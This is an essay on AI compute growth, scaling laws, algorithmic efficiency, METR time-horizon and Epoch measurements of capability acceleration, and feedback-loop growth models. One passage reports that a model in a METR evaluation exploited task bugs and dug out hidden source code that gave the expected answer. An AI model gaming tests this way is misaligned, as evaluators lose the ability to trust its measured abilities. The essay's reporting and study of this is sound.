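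*The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) gives the 2%, which includes what the five companies spent abroad. The two lowest figures cover investment in the United States. Epoch AI gives the 1.4%, which is double the earlier level, and *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives the 0.8%, which is the part due to AI. To isolate that part, Epoch counts only spending on computers above its previous trend, along with data center construction and networking equipment. The 0.8% is the best measure of the AI buildout's share of the US economy, while the 3% is a better measure of worldwide spending on chips and data centers.

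### The leading companies' share of capacity

The companies that build the best-known models use less of the world's AI computing capacity than their prominence suggests. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity on those dates at about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably used. The last figure is 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in operation at the time.

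Epoch is less sure about the others. It puts Anthropic at a million or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000, which brings the three companies' combined share to roughly 20 to 30% of the world total. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but they also used their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rented many to customers. If about half of that third went to their frontier AI work, the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

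These shares are changing quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so part of its growth came from a larger share of the world's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of a second site. The deal greatly increased Anthropic's computing power without adding to the world total.

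## Experiments on scale and better algorithms

The second step of the argument is that cheaper computation yields more capable AI. This is hard to test from history because budgets, chips and methods all changed at once. Experiments are a better test because researchers can train the same kind of model with different amounts of compute and change nothing else.

### Scaling laws

A language model's prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

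In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train models of many sizes, measure each one's loss on text it hasn't seen, and plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes. The best results at each level of compute lie close to a straight line, so they follow a power law:

loss ∝ C^(−α)

A language model's loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute and α is a constant. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found an α of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

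With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. The 2020 paper on this law favoured larger models, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) partly attribute the 2020 paper's error to the small size of its models and to parameters left out of its count.

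Researchers also changed the formula. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below, and the power law describes only the avoidable part above it:

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for this avoidable part and cite 0.154 from Hoffmann's team, which used different data. With an α of 0.093, ten times the compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. With an α of 0.154, ten times the compute removes 30%, and halving the loss takes about 90 times the compute. These returns are better than the 2020 figure implies, but they still diminish steeply. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an α of 0.093 means that avoidable loss falls by about 14% a year.

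### From prediction error to abilities

Such small falls matter because loss is an average per token, and the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If loss falls by 0.01, the probability that the model assigns to a text of 1,000 tokens rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Success rates rise much less, because few tasks require one exact text. But a single wrong step can ruin a long proof or program, so small improvements at each step compound in a similar way.

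*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Loss fell only 23% from GPT-3.5 to that model, but the lowest achievable loss is unknown. If it were 0.6, for example, this fall would have eliminated 59% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss.

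Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The experiments therefore strongly support the claim that more compute lowers prediction error, but give much weaker support to any forecast of a particular ability.

A company's methods change between models, so its record over time is also not a scaling-law experiment. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. OpenAI credits the steeper fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without saying how much came from each.

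### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of scale, researchers estimate how much the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. The most direct method is to train newer designs until they match an old score. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that by 2019 matching it took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. This method needs few assumptions, but their result covers only one task, at a level of performance that soon became easy to reach.

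In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), researchers led by Anson Ho fitted a formula to published results. The formula predicts a language model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the year it was published. The researchers treated the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over about a decade.

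Later models also used more compute, so the fit can easily attribute the effect of better algorithms to compute, or the reverse. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. In an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the paper's authors calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

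Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute with the method unchanged, and *b* rises as methods improve. Estimates of *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at four sizes, averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

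Small errors in *k* have large effects because it is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. The full range is 1 to 50, which is wide for a number that many forecasts rely on.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

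This rate depends largely on the starting points. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute for what they could do, so later models matched them with much less. Such comparisons show how fast others can catch up with an inefficient model, but they overstate how fast the best methods improve. Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The follower's total doesn't include the compute used to train the original model.

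| Method | Period | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to a fixed score (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Regression on published models (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Benchmark scores (Ho and colleagues) | mostly recent models | about 6× (1–50×) |
| Catching up with earlier models (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The rise in rates down the table is poor evidence of acceleration, because each row measures something different and the later ones include more kinds of improvement. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and adds that the guess might change from day to day.

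Even a tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Better training data probably explains part of the gain, since developers now filter their text heavily and generate some of it with other models. Another part may come from a few old inventions that help more as training runs grow.

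### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested that second explanation by experiment. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced individual components with older versions, a procedure called ablation. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

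The savings also overlapped. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network researchers used for language before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Any estimate that multiplies separately measured improvements is therefore likely to be too high.

The team then trained both types at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The compute saving was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. By contrast, the later improvements to the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size in the experiment.

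A little algebra shows why the saving can grow. Suppose avoidable loss falls as C^(−α) with the old design and as C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives a saving of

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

The saving is the same at any scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with compute if β is larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies an exponent of about 0.35 in the formula, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage.

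Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the results look like this:

| Change | Compute saved | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | yes |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | no |
| Total | 3,360× | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total saving. At 10¹⁶ operations, the saving could be only about 20-fold. A decade of Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement, so someone training tiny models may have gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from better chips.

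The biggest weakness is the extrapolation, which extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and magnifies small errors in the exponents. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out training data and everything invented after 2023. They conflict with the 2024 regression, which found that changes in the exponents contributed almost nothing. But that regression could easily have missed the effect if hardly anyone trained large LSTMs.

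The choice of baseline creates a further problem, whatever the exact exponents. If a series of ever larger models all used the same design, a Transformer with a feature that always halves the compute needed, their efficiency would grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of a plain Transformer. Since the design never changes, a measured rate of "algorithmic progress" can partly reflect larger training runs rather than new inventions.

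### How algorithmic gains depend on hardware

If much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at scale, algorithmic progress also slows when chips improve more slowly. In the earlier hypothetical, training compute grows threefold a year, or twofold if chips stop improving. Suppose that all algorithmic gains came from inventions like the Transformer, with an exponent of 0.35. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow 47% a year with improving chips, 27% without them, and not at all if compute stopped growing.

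Scale also affects what researchers can discover. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be excellent in a large one, so a developer short of chips could discard an advance as important as the Transformer.

This dependence probably doesn't explain the most recent progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute. At an exponent of 0.35, a fivefold increase makes older inventions only about 1.8 times as valuable, far too little to explain the difference between those models and GPT-4. The Epoch AI essay similarly says that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data seems the more natural explanation. Training after pretraining is another possible explanation.

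### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This hardly changes pretraining loss, as Kaplan's comparison in December 2026 shows. He set the published losses of OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

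| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 (reasoning) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise attributes most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 to reasoning and later training, because loss barely changed.

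In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI converted such gains into training compute saved and, as Gundlach and colleagues report, estimated that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold. That figure is useful as a rough guide, but the conversion has serious problems. It depends on how large an older kind of model would have to be to get the same score, and perhaps no size would be enough. The result also varies by task, since reasoning helps much more with a mathematical proof than with recalling a date. And developers publish too little about their reinforcement learning to show how much compute the gain required.

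Longer reasoning also moves part of the computation from training to inference, where it recurs with every answer. Suppose a reasoning model with 100 billion parameters takes 10²⁵ operations to train and performs as well as an ordinary model of the same size that takes 10²⁶. If the ordinary model answers in 1,000 tokens and the reasoning model in 10,000, then at two operations per parameter for each token, each answer takes an extra 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. After 50 billion answers, the extra inference equals the computation saved in training. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that number in 50 days.

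A method can therefore be ten times more efficient in training without being ten times more efficient over training and inference combined. This kind of progress also makes AI depend more on cheap inference, and therefore on memory capacity and bandwidth, which have improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

### Whether algorithms have dominated

In the same December article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. His co-founder Sam McCandlish was a little more cautious the same day, saying that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

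The low training compute of the Claude models is the best evidence for this view, because it rules out the simple explanation that they improved by growing along the usual trend. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, an outside research group with access to Anthropic's internal data, also "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's recent speed-up.

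The comparison of models with equal loss is weaker evidence. It shows that something other than pretraining made o3 better than GPT-4o, but part of the difference comes from the compute used for reinforcement learning and long answers. The evidence also comes mostly from one company, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. Developers with worse methods may depend more on large training runs.

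Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If much of Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing paid for the experiments behind the better algorithms, then hardware contributed to the gains Kaplan credits to algorithms, and counting only the operations in the final training run leaves out that contribution.

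## Tests of whether capability growth is speeding up

The most direct way to find out whether AI is improving faster is to test successive models and see whether their scores rise more steeply than before. Most benchmarks are unsuitable because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly. METR and Epoch AI have each built a measure that stays useful for longer.

### How METR measures time horizons

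A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

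1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

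In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed because it equates a task's difficulty with the time people take to do it. One of the tasks, a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A task can take people that long because it is intricate or because there is a lot to write, and only intricate tasks are necessarily hard for a machine.

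METR's own results partly support Marcus. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. On average, though, longer tasks are harder for models too, and a trend depends only on that average relationship.

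### Why the choice of scale matters

Epoch's combined benchmark score, the ECI, is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. For a single question, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of a correct answer are e^(a(θ − b)), so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. A steady rise in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the odds of success, as with chess ratings. Only an upward bend counts as acceleration on the ECI or on a logarithmic chart of time horizons.

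Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that there is no reason to treat either scale as the right one. Lewis argues that saying AI is improving exponentially or slowing down requires a scale on which each step is equally large, as degrees Celsius are for temperature, and that no such scale exists for capability. METR's time horizons rise ever more steeply when plotted in minutes, form a roughly straight line when plotted as logarithms, and would flatten out if plotted as logarithms of logarithms. The models are in the same order on all three scales.

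Lewis's objection is sound, but METR chose its scale before the newest models existed. If models follow a straight line on that scale for years and then rise above the line, something has changed, even if the size of the change has no natural unit.

### From seven months to three

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have been faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again.

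| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The first row under "new tasks" still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, below the long-run figure of 196 days, so the recent trend is almost certainly steeper than the long-run one. The size of the difference is unclear because changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and METR gives no interval for the last row, which covers only a few models.

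In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Beyond that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. A small improvement in a model can therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a large improvement.

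Models crossed this easy stretch in 2024. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). It doubled every 82 days, and about three-quarters of those doublings came below 30 minutes. After the easy stretch, it doubled about every 110 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The scale therefore probably makes growth in 2024 look faster than it was, but later growth was still much faster than one doubling every seven months.

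METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are another weak point. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would stay the same. The error would distort the trend only if it varied with task length. That could easily happen, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

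The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year, attributes it to reinforcement learning, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers can increase the computing power they use for reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small share of their total, but once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

### The limits of the measure

METR could not test that prediction well because its tasks became too easy for newer models. In May 2026 it added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model fails only a few tasks, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of results.

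Cheating made this worse. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it dug out hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
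|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 2026 data are consistent with the best models being on the old trend or far above it.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a revised assessment of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

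Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so progress in coding and mathematics may not carry over to choosing a research direction. These results come from a single date, so METR will have to repeat the tests on later models to measure how fast judgment is improving.

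### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace using data up to the end of 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by less, 40%, starting in October 2024.

Epoch's published scores show a similar speed-up, but its size depends on the starting point. The best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 (Google's GLaM) to 127.3 in April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo), or 7.9 points a year. It then reached 154.0 by November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), or 16.6 points a year, 2.1 times the earlier rate. Starting three months later, with GPT-3.5 at 118.6, lowers the earlier rate to 4.2 points a year and makes the later rate about four times as high. Some of the later growth may have been catching up, because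 the best score rose only 1.5 points in the thirteen months after GPT-4, just before the change.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a stricter test. It compares eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. A flexible curve can always fit old data closely, so Epoch judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curves to the scores of early models, measured their prediction errors on scores from the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the process.

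On three of the four measures, curves that allow for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress, and the conclusions held in all four.

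WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. But the exception fits the simple explanation that progress sped up on the kinds of tasks developers trained for.

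A pair of straight lines also shows only limited acceleration. The growth rate rose once, when the method changed, and then stayed the same, as it did for processors between 1986 and 2003. Kurzweil's claim requires the rate to keep rising. Epoch couldn't determine whether it does, because several curves with a continuously rising rate predicted almost as well as the pair of lines.

### METR's report on Anthropic

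Newer evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, they had test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and measures of algorithmic efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it free access to their models.

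In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, Anthropic's progress in that one year would have taken about two. METR judges overall that the pace has doubled, but with less certainty, giving a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

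METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, and growth at the usual rate would have produced only the usual rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI use explains about 80% of the speed-up. If progress doubled, the other 20% would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). METR adds that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

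The comparison period began around the time of the speed-up that Epoch dates to April 2024. If both findings are right, growth has sped up twice in about two years, which looks much more like real acceleration than a single change of method would. However, the two findings come from different sets of models, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

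The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's figure is 1.9 because it includes newer models. The difference is small, but the added models affect the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Leaving out the internal models would also bias the estimate, because a company that delays its releases would seem to be slowing down.

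Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. METR did reach its own judgment, finding that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

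METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's text, includes them. The index may exaggerate general progress because its tasks are easy to check. But it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### What employees report about their own productivity

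Employees' own estimates are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

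People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer models. In February 2026, it reported no clear effect on the speed of newly recruited programmers, but the people and tasks that gain most from AI had tended to drop out (METR, 2026).

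An earlier Anthropic survey gave a median productivity multiplier of four. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticized the company's survey evidence for its small sample and its framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests interpreting such a claim to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

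Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from something easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

Code written by AI may be wordier or less useful, and Kwa's central estimate is that AI assistance multiplies research labour by about 2.5. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55).

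That is the same factor of 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution. The match is partly luck, since Kwa's data are from a few months earlier and the exponents are a guess. But taken literally, the polls would give a speedup of 12^0.55, or nearly four times, which is more than METR found from all causes combined. A doubling of the pace fits the code counts much better than the polls.

AI seems to produce this speed-up mainly by assisting people. METR tested how well agents do research alone by asking them to shorten a training run that volunteers had already made far faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the run by about 1% and 1.5%, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. People had needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Those models are older than the internal ones in the Anthropic report, and METR sees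 signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

### One company and the wider trend

An acceleration at Anthropic could partly reflect one company catching up or pulling ahead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises this problem for revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualized growth rate of 81 times. Todd asks whether it can keep growing tenfold a year once Anthropic has most of the market, or will slow to OpenAI's pace when there are few customers left to take. Only continued tenfold growth would be an acceleration for AI as a whole.

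Total revenue growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one triples every year while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 6.5-fold in the first year and 8.4-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

This explanation doesn't work for METR's index, which follows a single company. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026, which is some sign of a speed-up elsewhere. But no outside group has published a similar study of OpenAI or Google, and a benchmark index shows little about how models differ by subject. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores suggest.

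Data from everyday work give less support to the claim of acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to show that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend predicts. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where the case for acceleration is strongest. METR had warned that models do worse on messy tasks than on its tidy ones, so lower success on messy work is expected, but slower growth is surprising. If the slower growth lasts, the speed-up in test scores overstates the speed-up in useful work.

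## Growth models with and without hardware progress

Test scores can show that AI progress has sped up, but not whether it will keep speeding up, which depends on the cause. The usual proposed cause is a feedback loop in which better computers or better AI speed up the research that produces their successors. Such a loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because research can also get harder as it advances. Growth models show which effect is stronger under given assumptions.

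### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that people use each generation of technology to create the next, so progress feeds on itself. Kurzweil put it into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *V* be computing speed per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly:

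V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W, so knowledge grows exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. The feedback loop alone therefore does not increase the growth rate.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that society devotes to computation, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as c₃ × e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and speed, dW/dt = c₂ × N × V, which gives

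growth rate of W = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t)

W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) × e^(c₄t))

Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. All of the acceleration comes from rising budgets, so the growth rate would stay constant if budgets levelled off.

The model also implies that the growth rate of computing speed per dollar should rise in proportion to spending, but price records contradict this. By Grace's figures, growth in computing per dollar had slowed sharply by 2017. Any later increase in that growth rate for AI chips was small compared with the growth in AI budgets.

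Stronger feedback can produce infinite growth at a finite date, a mathematical singularity. An equation as simple as dW/dt = W² does so. Kurzweil rejected such equations because matter and energy are finite. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored them by assuming that each new idea multiplies computing speed, so that V = e^W. If people add ideas at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. If computers also add ideas in proportion to their speed, then

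dW/dt = 1 + V

where the 1 stands for the people. The solution, V = 1 / (e^(−t) − 1), goes to infinity at t = 0. Long before that, it is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential, so decades of straight lines on a logarithmic chart can't rule it out.

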